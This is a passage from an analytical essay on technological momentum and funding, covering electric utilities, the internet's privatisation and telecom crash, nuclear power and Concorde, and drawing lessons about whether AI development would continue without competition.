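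Utilities could cover their costs before that surge in factory productivity. People were buying electric light in the 1880s, and streetcar companies were the largest users of electricity by the late 1890s, about twenty years before the surge. A technology can therefore fund its own growth while its main economic benefit is still decades away, if enough early users find it worth the price. Some utilities also paid to speed up adoption. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free, which made sense for a company that expected to sell those manufacturers electricity for years.

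### Expansion without direct competition

Electricity began as a competitive business. Platt (1991), in *The Electric City*, describes how central stations competed sharply with other utilities and with generators that served a single building from the 1880s to the 1910s. He argues that regional monopoly came about through business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences, and that nothing in the technology made it inevitable.

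Insull undercut other suppliers in Chicago. In 1907, according to EBSCO's *Samuel Insull*, he merged his two companies into Commonwealth Edison and obtained a 40-year franchise from the city. Devine's chronology dates state-regulated territorial monopolies to the same year. Most of the improvement in generation came after 1907, as did most of the growth in factory electrification, with the capacity of factory motors increasing more than sevenfold between 1909 and 1929.

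Regulation was one of several pressures that took the place of competition for the same customers, because it gave companies a reason to build. A state commission typically set prices so that a utility could recover its operating costs and earn a fair return on the capital it had invested. If the commission allowed 6 per cent, a company with $100 million of approved investment could earn $6 million a year, and another $10 million of generators would raise that to $6.6 million. The commission could reject spending it thought wasteful, and the company might earn less than the allowed return if customers bought less than it expected. But a monopoly with steady customers could borrow cheaply. *Public Utilities*, an industry booklet, argued that investors would not risk new money unless the original investors had received a fair return. The industry had an interest in making this argument, but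 it did need new capital.

Rising demand made this investment safer. If a utility built a large station too early, demand usually caught up within a few years. Bigger turbines also cost less per unit of capacity, so each expansion let the utility buy better equipment.

The manufacturers of that equipment still competed. General Electric and Westinghouse wanted the same orders, and a utility could favour whichever offered the more efficient machine. But their competition was imperfect, and in 1961 a federal court punished both companies and other manufacturers for fixing the prices of heavy electrical equipment.

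Utilities also faced a threat from city governments, which could build their own plants or buy out an electricity company they disliked, and some did. State regulation reduced this threat because, as David and Wright point out, it let utilities largely escape the control of town governments. But the threat remained, and it gave private monopolies a reason to keep their prices down and their service acceptable.

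Electricity's history is therefore evidence against the idea that a technology improves only while its suppliers compete for the same customers, but it doesn't show that improvement needs no competition at all. Utilities still had to offer something better than the power many factories could generate themselves. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of it from utilities. Manufacturers also competed with each other, which gave each a reason to want cheaper power and a better factory.

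### Where self-funding failed

Insull's success made growth look endless, and he borrowed on that assumption. In 1912 he set up a holding company, a company that exists to own shares in others. Holding companies gave many small utilities access to engineers and capital, but also let a few people control a great deal of other people's money.

Suppose, for example, that a utility has raised $64 million, half by selling bonds and half by selling voting shares. Half of the shares, worth $16 million, are enough to control it. A holding company can raise that $16 million in the same way, so $4 million is enough to control the holding company and, through it, the utility. A second holding company on top reduces the sum to $1 million.

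The same structure magnified losses. If the bonds at every level pay 5 per cent, the utility earns 6 per cent on its capital, and each company passes all its profit upwards, shareholders in the top company earn 13 per cent. If the utility's earnings fall by a quarter, the shareholders' return drops to 1 per cent. If earnings fall slightly more, the top company can't pay its bondholders, even though the utility is still profitable.

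Platt told PBS that by 1929 Insull's companies apparently controlled about one-eighth of the country's electricity. They had sold shares door to door to their own customers, many of whom had never owned any before. After the stock market crash, Insull lost his personal fortune trying to hold up the share price, and many small investors lost their savings. A jury later acquitted him of fraud. Platt thinks the jury was right, because Insull believed in what he was selling.

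Commonwealth Edison struggled during the Depression but survived because Chicago still needed electricity. Financing that depends on expected growth can collapse even when customers keep paying for what they already use. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put the holding companies under federal supervision and forced the sprawling groups to break up into simpler ones, most serving a single connected region.

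Many farms never got a line. Suppose a mile of line costs $1,500. That is $30 per customer in a town with 50 customers per mile, but $500 in farming country with three. Most farms also used too little electricity to cover the difference.

Insull tried to prove that rural service could be profitable by wiring farms around his own country estate in Lake County, north of Chicago. MasterResource, a free-market blog, calls the results spectacular and reports that the load factor doubled to 29 per cent while fuel costs fell by 70 per cent. Platt, however, suspects that Insull manipulated the accounts, and says that the experiment worked only because the district was full of very rich country estates. Platt's doubt seems justified, because private companies left most American farms without service for another two decades. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity from a utility.

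The Rural Electrification Administration, which the federal government created in 1935, lent money at low interest, mainly to farmer-owned cooperatives. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. Farmers repaid the loans through their bills, so users eventually paid for most of the lines, but they could not have borrowed on those terms without the government. The industry had funded its own expansion to the customers who were cheapest to reach, and extending service to the rest required outside support.

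### The efficiency of power stations stopped rising

The efficiency of electricity generation improved for decades and then leveled off. In 1950 the average American steam plant turned about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into electricity. By the mid-1960s the share had risen to about a third, where it remained at the end of the century. The historian Richard Hirsh, in *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), calls this technological stasis.

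Physics and materials explain much of it. The maximum efficiency of any engine that runs on heat is

1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 538°C and cooling water at 27°C, the ceiling is about 63 per cent. Heating the steam to 649°C raises it only to about 67 per cent, and real plants fall far short of either figure. The Eddystone station near Philadelphia tried steam at about the higher temperature around 1960. The special alloys it needed were expensive and gave trouble, and its operators later ran it cooler. Most utilities decided that the fuel they might save was not worth the extra cost and breakdowns. Nuclear plants did not help on this measure, because they use cooler steam.

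Monopoly may have contributed to the slowdown, but rivals facing the same limits would probably have slowed as well. Combined-cycle stations are better evidence that utilities had stopped looking hard enough for improvements. These stations burn gas in a turbine and use its exhaust heat to make steam, and the best now convert more than 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity. They drew on jet-engine research, much of which governments had funded because of military rivalry, and they spread widely only after Congress had begun to open electricity generation to independent companies in 1978. Cheap gas also helped, so it is hard to say how much competition contributed. Still, the next big improvement in efficiency came partly from government funding and new competitors, which weakens the case that customers' payments alone would have been enough to sustain progress.

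Americans kept using more electricity after steam plants stopped improving. They bought about five times as much in 2005 as in 1960. They found new uses for it, such as air conditioning and computers, and the devices improved even though the electricity itself stayed the same.

Demand levelled off much later. From 2005 to 2020, annual sales stayed between about 3.6 and 3.9 trillion kilowatt-hours even though the economy grew, because lamps and appliances became more efficient and the economy shifted away from heavy industry. Utilities kept repairing lines and replacing old power stations, despite slow growth in demand and little progress in steam technology, because homes, hospitals and factories depended on electricity. Demand has since risen again, partly because of data centres, including those for AI.

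### What carries over to AI

AI companies also have large fixed costs that more customers can help to cover. The computers that run their models have busy and quiet hours, much like a power station. A company can use the same machines for more of the day if it has users in several time zones, or customers who will accept a slower answer overnight at a lower price. The training cost per user also falls as more people pay for a model. But customers can leave a model for a better one within months, so an AI developer has less time to recover what it spent than the owner of a power station, which could earn money for decades.

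A kilowatt-hour in 2026 does the same work as a kilowatt-hour in 1926. Better generators made electricity cheaper and more reliable, but not more capable. AI developers can sell a model that does things its predecessor could not, and customers may pay extra for it. This gives developers a reason to keep improving their product that utilities never had. But falling prices and rising use, the usual signs of progress in electricity, would not by themselves show that frontier AI development was continuing.

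Regulated monopoly would be harder to copy for AI. A commission could compare the price of a turbine with the power it would produce, and let the utility charge customers for it over thirty years. Nobody can forecast the value of a training run nearly as well, so a regulator would have trouble deciding which runs customers should pay for. It also made sense to give one electric company a whole territory, because running a second set of wires to each building would be wasteful, but a customer can reach several AI companies through the same internet connection.

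The timing of electricity's plateau is also weak evidence about when AI progress might slow, because steam plants approached limits of temperature and materials that engineers could calculate. Any limits on AI are less well understood, and developers might reach one soon or not for a long time.

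## How the internet outlived its government funding and its investment crash

Public money paid for the internet during its first 25 years. The US government then left the network to private companies, whose customers could pay for it. Those companies built far more capacity than anyone needed, and dozens went bankrupt after 2000. People still used the internet more every year during the crash, while American carriers cut their investment by half.

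### ARPANET and NSFNET

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the US defence department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The internet's first sponsor therefore came out of the same rivalry as the Apollo programme. ARPA wanted the researchers it funded to share expensive computers over long distances. Its network, ARPANET, linked its first computers in October 1969, three months after the first Moon landing.

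The network's planners were mostly wrong about what it would be good for. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in *Internet growth* that they expected packet switching, which breaks messages into small pieces that share the same lines, to survive faults better than the telephone network and to use lines more efficiently. Some thirty years later, it had done neither. Citing Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* (1999), he adds that the planners did not consider e-mail a necessary feature, yet it became the network's main attraction for two decades.

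In the early 1970s ARPA offered ARPANET to the telephone company AT&T, the obvious private buyer. AT&T declined because a market of a few dozen research sites did not interest it, so the network remained publicly funded.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, became the internet's main sponsor in the 1980s. Its network, NSFNET, gave universities access to a handful of supercomputer centres. The NSF paid for a national backbone, and regional networks connected campuses to it. Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* records that the backbone ran at 1.5 megabits per second in 1988 and at 45 by 1991. When the defence department shut down ARPANET in 1990, its users could already use NSFNET instead.

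### How the NSF withdrew

Academic networks used NSFNET for free, but the NSF's acceptable use policy kept most commercial traffic off it. According to Living Internet, the NSF admitted companies' research arms in March 1991 if they engaged in "open scholarly communication and research". In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, the network engineer John Curran (2015) recalls further significant changes in 1992.

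The restriction helped create a private industry. A company that wanted to send ordinary business traffic across the country had to pay someone other than the NSF to carry it. Regional academic networks were short of money and found it hard to refuse paying customers, according to Fast Company Middle East, and early commercial providers such as PSINet grew out of these networks. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* reports that in 1991 commercial networks set up their own exchange to pass traffic to each other without using NSFNET.

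According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran networking at the NSF, thought the agency should create the initial demand for a commercial service and then withdraw, because a government body should not compete with viable businesses. The NSF paid for public exchange points where private networks could connect, and it closed its backbone on 30 April 1995. It didn't cut off the universities all at once. *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), by Barry Leiner, Vinton Cerf and other engineers who had worked on the network, says the NSF redistributed the money it saved to regional networks so they could buy connections from private carriers.

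By 1995 the private carriers could build on existing technology. Telephone lines ran to almost every home and office, and many homes had a personal computer. Anyone could use the internet's technical standards without a licence. Companies sold the routers that direct traffic. Merit, the Michigan organisation that ran the NSFNET backbone, says in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) that commercial manufacturers adopted many techniques from NSFNET's machines. The World Wide Web gave ordinary people a reason to subscribe, and public money had also helped to develop it. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund, and one of the NSF's supercomputer centres released Mosaic, the first popular browser, in 1993.

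### What ARPANET had and Apollo lacked

A new user cost the internet's sponsor little, because a university or company that joined usually paid for its own computers and at least part of its connection. Each new member also made the network more useful to everyone already on it. An extra Moon landing, by contrast, needed another rocket and did not make the next one cheaper for someone else.

NSFNET also cost little. According to *A Brief History of the Internet*, the NSF spent about $200 million on it between 1986 and 1995. That is less than 1 per cent of what Apollo cost, even before adjusting for inflation. Private carriers had to replace tens of millions of dollars a year in funding, while a private replacement for NASA would have had to find billions.

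ARPANET could also carry any kind of data, so its users could invent e-mail or the web without asking for a new network. The Saturn V could launch other things, such as the Skylab space station, but each new use needed expensive new hardware and NASA's approval.

Finally, businesses were already paying for leased private lines to carry data between their own offices. Odlyzko estimates that this traffic grew by 20 to 30 per cent a year in the 1980s. The internet offered them a cheaper and more flexible way to do the same thing.

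The internet is therefore the closest case of a state-sponsored project that became self-sustaining. It supports the amended form of premise 1, that an effort ends when its sponsor's motive does unless someone else has started paying for it. But becoming self-sustaining took 26 years. If the government had withdrawn when AT&T said no, there might have been too few users to keep the network going.

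The handover is much weaker evidence about what would happen without rivalry, because commercial competition increased as the government withdrew. In Digitopoly's *Twenty years of the Commercial Internet* (2015), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that privatisation succeeded because no one company or agency controlled technical improvement, so many suppliers could pursue every opportunity. If he is right, the internet needed competition more after 1995 than before.

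### Why carriers built too much

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation that made the market's future very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the industry to new competitors. Many of them raised money on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

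Odlyzko showed that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold each year and almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Even with 500 million people online, each would have needed to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most used modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second, for less than an hour a day. Traffic did grow at about the claimed rate for a short period in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled once a year.

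The mistake had enormous consequences because it compounded. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that at the end of 1997 voice calls took up 45 per cent of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks, private data lines another 45 per cent and the internet only 10 per cent. Voice was growing at 10 per cent a year, private lines at 40 per cent and the internet at 100 per cent. Four years at those rates would turn 100 units of demand into

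45 × 1.1⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 10 × 2⁴ ≈ 66 + 173 + 160 = 399,

which matches his finding that demand rose about fourfold by the end of 2001. If the internet's share had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold.

Carriers increased the total miles of fibre fivefold over those four years, and new equipment could send about 100 times as much data down each strand. Potential capacity therefore rose around 500-fold. That was more than 100 times the actual growth in demand, though it would have been too little if the popular claim had been true.

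In June 2001 Deseret News reported that 95 per cent of fibre-optic lines were idle. Carriers objected that such counts should exclude fibre without the equipment to light it. This was a reasonable objection, since a company that has already dug a trench can add spare strands cheaply. But lit capacity was also plentiful. In January 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that even if transatlantic demand doubled, it would fill less than a sixth of existing capacity (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2002).

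Prices collapsed as a result. One carrier told Deseret News that a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million two years later.

### Traffic grew while investment fell

The table compares capital spending by the main American broadband carriers with worldwide internet traffic. The spending figures come from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). The traffic figures are estimates by the equipment maker Cisco, which Wikipedia's *Internet traffic* reproduces. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

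| Year | US carriers' capital spending ($ billion) | World traffic (petabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 1.9 |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 5.4 |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 12 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 28 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 84 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 197 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 405 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 784 |
| 2004 | 57.5 | 1,477 |

Between 2000 and 2003, traffic grew more than ninefold while the carriers' spending fell by 52 per cent. The two figures cover different areas, but Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* reports that American backbone traffic also roughly doubled in 2001.

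Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and nearly 500,000 American jobs in two years (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2002). WorldCom had just filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in history. Light Reading's *Chapter 11* (2003) reported that roughly 87 carriers had entered bankruptcy protection since 2000.

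Most of those carriers were still operating. Powell said that in all 23 bankruptcies of fixed-line and fixed-wireless carriers since November 2001, customers had suffered only very minor disruptions. Regulation helped, because a bankrupt carrier had to give notice before it stopped serving anyone, and the commission pressed the courts to protect customers. The networks were also worth running because their owners had already paid for the cables, and customers' bills could cover operating costs even when they couldn't cover the debt.

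The clearest example is Global Crossing, an owner of undersea cables that investors once valued at $50 billion. It entered bankruptcy in January 2002 but still signed 2,000 new customers that year, according to *Is bankruptcy the end or the beginning?*. A Singaporean company then bought 61 per cent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at less than 1 per cent of its former worth. Because the new owners had so little to recover, they could threaten to undercut carriers that had stayed solvent. The original investors' losses therefore helped pay for the cheap bandwidth that users had afterwards.

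The revenues of American telephone and internet companies kept rising too. In *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world*, Odlyzko (2002) puts the sector's revenue growth at 5 to 10 per cent a year, faster than the economy but far too slow to support the construction boom. He concludes that the crash was really a crash for the carriers' equipment suppliers. Those suppliers depended on expansion, while users could keep using the equipment carriers already had.

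Dependence on the internet thus protected its operation and spread, but not investors or the pace of building. The carriers' annual spending has not regained its 2000 level since, even before adjusting for inflation. It came closest in 2022, at $102.4 billion, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024. Official statistics on communication structures, which leave out equipment, show a milder slump. FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures* shows that this spending fell by about a quarter from 2001 to 2003 and passed its old peak by 2006.

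Progress also slows less than a fall in spending suggests. The cost of equipment per unit of data carried kept falling, so a carrier could spend half as much and still improve its network. Likewise, an AI company that halved its spending might not halve its rate of improvement. But telecom users had years of spare capacity to grow into, and AI users would have that only if a crash came when many data centres were partly idle.

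### Perez's installation and deployment periods

The economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), argues that crashes of this kind are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She divides industrial history since 1771 into five surges, each lasting roughly half a century:

- mechanised cotton and canals;
- steam power and railways;
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering;
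- oil, cars and mass production;
- computers and telecommunications.

A surge begins with an *installation period*. Investors looking for quick gains fund the new technology and its infrastructure well ahead of demand, share prices rise beyond what the companies' earnings can justify, and a crash follows. Governments then reform finance and other institutions. In the *deployment period* that follows, established companies use the cheap infrastructure, and the benefits spread through the economy.

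The telecom crash fits this account well. If AI followed the same pattern, a crash would interrupt its development and transfer it to owners willing to wait longer for returns, and AI would become widely used afterwards.

Five cases are a small sample, however, and Perez chose and dated them knowing how each had turned out. Her list contains only technologies that reached wide use, so it cannot show how often a speculative boom leads to nothing. Her dating is also flexible. She places the crash of the steel and electricity surge in the 1890s and assigns the crash of 1929 to cars and mass production, although the electric utility collapse that ruined Samuel Insull and his shareholders came after 1929. After the 2008 financial crisis, she treated it and the dot-com crash as two parts of one long turning point.

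Her theory doesn't give investors or governments a clear forecast for AI either, because it allows two conflicting readings. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as part of the computing surge that began in the 1970s, so its speculative period should already be over. Someone who regards AI as the start of a sixth surge would expect the crash still to come.

A narrower part of her account does hold up. After a crash, new owners can buy useful assets for a fraction of what they originally cost, as happened with Global Crossing. How much that helps depends on how long the assets last.

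### What an AI crash would leave behind

An optical fibre can work for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Most of the growth in potential capacity between 1997 and 2001 came from such equipment. But in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network operators, Odlyzko gives his impression that much of the fibre from the boom may never have been used, because better fibre came on the market before carriers needed it. He adds that carriers had often laid four conduits and filled only one, and that some later pulled new fibre through the empty ones. The conduits may therefore have been the most durable asset, though this is tentative, since Odlyzko asks other operators for firmer data.

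AI data centres also have durable parts, including the buildings and grid connections, but most of the money goes on equipment that ages faster. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50–60 billion, about $35 billion of which goes to Nvidia.

Estimates differ on how quickly the chips lose their value. In January 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it spreads the cost of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The choice has a large effect on reported profits, because spreading the cost of a $30,000 chip over three years instead of six raises the annual expense from $5,000 to $10,000.

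The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that chips go out of date in two or three years and that the large technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That month Michael Intrator, who runs the chip-rental company CoreWeave, offered evidence that chips stay useful for longer. He said that a new customer had taken some of his H100 chips, a 2022 design, at 95 per cent of the original price when an earlier contract ended, and that customers had booked all his A100s, a 2020 design. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy chips and spreads their cost over six years, so Intrator has a financial interest in chips lasting a long time. Rents during a boom are also weak evidence of what chips would rent for after a crash.

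Part of the disagreement comes from treating outdated chips as useless. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the power costs about 11 cents an hour. If the owner rents the chip out for $2 an hour, the price could fall by 90 per cent and still cover the electricity. The owner might scrap it anyway if the site had no spare power and a new chip could do four times the work with the same supply. After a crash, fewer companies would be buying new chips, so owners would have less reason to replace old ones, which might stay in use longer than Burry expects.

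Chips also fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faulty chip memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, then at that rate the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year and around 38 per cent in five years. The true loss is probably lower, because technicians can repair some faults and training may strain chips more than serving users does.

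An AI crash would therefore probably leave less lasting hardware per dollar than the telecom crash did. The trained models would survive, since they are files that a company can copy, and new owners could run them on the remaining chips for some years. But those owners would have to start replacing the chips much sooner than the owners of bankrupt fibre networks had to replace their cables.

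## Why dependence preserves a technology without always improving it

Demand from electricity customers kept power stations running after their efficiency stopped rising, and demand from internet users kept bankrupt carriers' cables in service while investment halved. Historians and economists have several theories of why people keep a technology once they depend on it. Most of these theories predict that people will keep maintaining the technology and that its use will keep spreading, but few explain why anyone would pay for something better. This is the main gap in the argument that AI development would continue without competitive pressure.

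### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of *technological momentum* in work published between 1969 and 1994. He applied it to whole systems, such as an electricity network together with its engineers, managers and lenders. A system has mass (its machines and buildings), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, lists the four sources of momentum that Hughes gave in 1994: acquired skills, enormous physical structures, special-purpose machines and bureaucracy. Society mostly shapes a young system, but a system with high momentum has more influence on society.

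Hughes's first example was the German chemical industry. During the First World War, engineers at BASF mastered the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia at high pressure. They later used the same skills to make petrol from coal. IG Farben, the company that absorbed BASF, was producing 100,000 tons a year at its Leuna plant by 1931, but the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply the Nazi government, and Hughes thought it did so partly because it was determined to save the plant.

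Momentum did produce a new technology in this case, because skilled people wanted another problem to work on. But ordinary customers would not pay enough for the petrol, so the company needed a state to buy it. Apollo's contractors had a similar interest in continuing, but they never found a second buyer.

Hughes considered momentum a conservative force. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he distinguished conservative inventions, which correct weak points in an existing system, from radical ones, which start a new system and which established companies often reject. Momentum should therefore lead to upkeep, growth and steady refinement in the same direction. Training a larger AI model of a familiar kind would count as refinement, and developers already have the staff and data centres for it, so the theory gives the weak claim some support. The theory explains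 why people inside the industry would want to continue, but not where they would get the money.

### How early users tip later ones

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled buyers choosing between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Half are R buyers, who naturally prefer technology A, and half are S buyers, who prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at that moment. The numbers below are illustrative.

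| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 5, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S | 5, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

Suppose the first three buyers are R types, who all choose A. The fourth is an S type. To her, A is worth 5 + (2 × 3) = 11 and B is worth 10, so she chooses A even though she naturally prefers B. Her choice extends A's lead, so everyone after her chooses A too. If the first three buyers had been S types, everyone after them would have chosen B. If the early buyers are mixed, the lead moves up and down until eventually one technology is three buyers ahead, and every later buyer chooses it.

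This is lock-in, and it gets harder to undo as A's sales grow. After 20 sales of A and none of B, an S buyer values A at 45 and B at 10. B's value to her would have to rise by more than 35 for her to choose it, so a small tax or subsidy would not be enough.

The technology improves throughout this process, but only because the model assumes that it does. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) explains that makers learn from users' experience and build better variants. Nobody in the model pays for research. The learning can also run out, and Arthur notes that if the benefits of adoption level off, the two technologies may share the market. His theory is thus mainly about which of several competing technologies spreads. A developer may improve a frontier AI model by learning from its users, but someone still has to pay for the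 training run.

Arthur also assumes that nobody owns or prices either technology. If a company owned one, lock-in could slow improvement, because the company would have less reason to spend money on keeping customers who can't easily leave.

### Skills, software and procedures

Arthur thought the most common real cases of lock-in did not fit his formal model. In these cases, people adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, but by the time those circumstances change, they have built too much around it to switch. The QWERTY keyboard is his best-known example. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it. Typing bars disappeared long ago, but the layout is still on almost every computer. It is disputed how much better a rival layout would be, but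 QWERTY clearly did not survive by continuing to improve. Railway track gauges are similar. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it, which gives every railway a reason not to change it.

In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office identified ten federal computer systems, between 8 and 51 years old, in critical need of modernisation. The government was then spending about 80 per cent of its information technology budget on operating and maintaining existing systems. Agencies could not stop paying for those systems, which left less money to replace them. Investment in skills, software and procedures therefore predicts upkeep very well, but upkeep sometimes takes money away from improvement.

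However, using a technology can also lead to its improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whose definition of a general-purpose technology requires continued improvement, described how this could happen. When firms invent new uses for a technology, a better version becomes worth more to them, and a better version in turn encourages more inventions. But they also argued that the technology's developers and the firms that invent uses for it each ignore the benefits their inventions bring to the other, so both invest too little.

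Dependence on AI may lead to better AI largely through investors' expectations. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a loop in which finance pays for data centres, data centres make capable models possible, and expected gains in productivity attract more finance. But capability does not guarantee those gains. A bank could depend completely on an AI system while investors concluded that a better one would earn them nothing.

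### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technologies. At first, people can change a technology easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Later, "when the need for change is apparent, change has become expensive" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adapted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

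Those groups would defend what they already have. A ban on larger training runs would let businesses keep the AI models they use now, so most of the opposition would come from developers, chipmakers and investors. They might well win through their money and political influence, but users' dependence would have little to do with it.

Users sometimes oppose improvement, too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

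Collingridge's dilemma therefore implies that a widely used technology will be hard to remove, but it gives little basis for predicting whether the technology will improve. Some widely used technologies have still been removed. Governments were able to ban leaded petrol, after decades of use almost everywhere, because refiners had other ways to make suitable fuel. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers often cite Collingridge but seldom engage with his work in depth. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could still correct later, so he did not regard late control as hopeless.

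### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a good test because upkeep of existing reactors continued after orders for new ones stopped. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. They ordered two in 1978 and none for the rest of the century. Utilities eventually cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered since the 1950s, including all 41 ordered between 1974 and 1978.

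The reactors they did finish kept running. These figures come from the US Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Working reactors | Output (billion kilowatt-hours) | Output as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 83 | 54% |
| 1980 | 71 | 251 | 56% |
| 1990 | 112 | 577 | 66% |
| 2000 | 104 | 754 | 88% |
| 2010 | 104 | 807 | 91% |
| 2020 | 94 | 790 | 92% |

Much of the growth up to 1990 came from reactors that utilities had ordered before the collapse. Between 1990 and 2000, operators raised output by 31 per cent even though the number of reactors fell by eight. Competition seems to have helped. Deregulation and consolidation put many reactors under companies selling power in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, mostly because the reactors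 spent less time shut down.

Reactor orders collapsed largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. Before 1973 it had grown by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, demand would almost double in the ten years a reactor could take to build. At 2.5 per cent, closer to the rate that followed, it would rise by only 28 per cent. Construction costs, interest rates and safety requirements also rose. Customers depended on electricity as much as before, but they didn't need many more power stations and had no reason to care whether those stations were nuclear.

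The next reactors that an American utility both ordered and finished were two at the Vogtle site in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. When technology companies began looking for more power, restarting an old reactor was easier than building a new one. In 2024 the owner of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania site of the 1979 accident, agreed to restart it and sell Microsoft electricity from it for 20 years.

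France kept building reactors for longer than the United States because its government was committed to nuclear power and had a national monopoly that could borrow and build on its behalf. In March 1974, after the oil shock, the government launched a programme of standardised reactors, and the state electricity company, EDF, faced no competitors or hostile local regulators in carrying it out. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 per cent in 1974 to about 75 per cent by 1990.

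But dependence didn't sustain construction in France either. EDF started no new reactors between 1991 and 2007, because the country already had more than enough. France relied on nuclear power more than any other large country, but its electricity users gave EDF no reason to build a better reactor. EDF began building a new design at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. Long gaps in construction also seem to have eroded some of the skills that Hughes counted among the sources of momentum. AI developers that stopped training large models for a decade might have the same trouble restarting, even if people had kept using the existing models.

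Concorde worked, but air travel did not depend on it. The British and French governments paid for the supersonic airliner, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 entered airline service. Passengers valued the speed, but they could take a slower plane, and most already had to outside a handful of routes. The manufacturers considered a longer-range version but dropped it for lack of orders. Air France and British Airways retired their fleets after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in demand. Air travel continued without them, whereas closing all reactors at once would have caused shortages, which is why reactors outlasted their construction boom.

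### When momentum breaks

Hughes thought a system's momentum could be overcome. In his examples, the Great Depression broke the power of the Electric Bond and Share Company, an American utility holding company, petrol shortages changed the design of cars, the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power, and the explosion of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 sidetracked human spaceflight.

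In most of these cases, growth or direction changed while ordinary use continued. Homes still had electricity after the holding companies fell, and people still drove. The Shuttle stopped flying for 32 months, but it was the only one of these systems that few people needed from day to day.

Utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident is a poor explanation for the collapse in orders. Hughes gave a better one in 1987. According to Shields, he argued that utility managers had wrongly assumed reactors would fit easily into their established pattern of growth, and that changes in oil supply, environmental opposition and declining returns from more efficient generating equipment upset that pattern.

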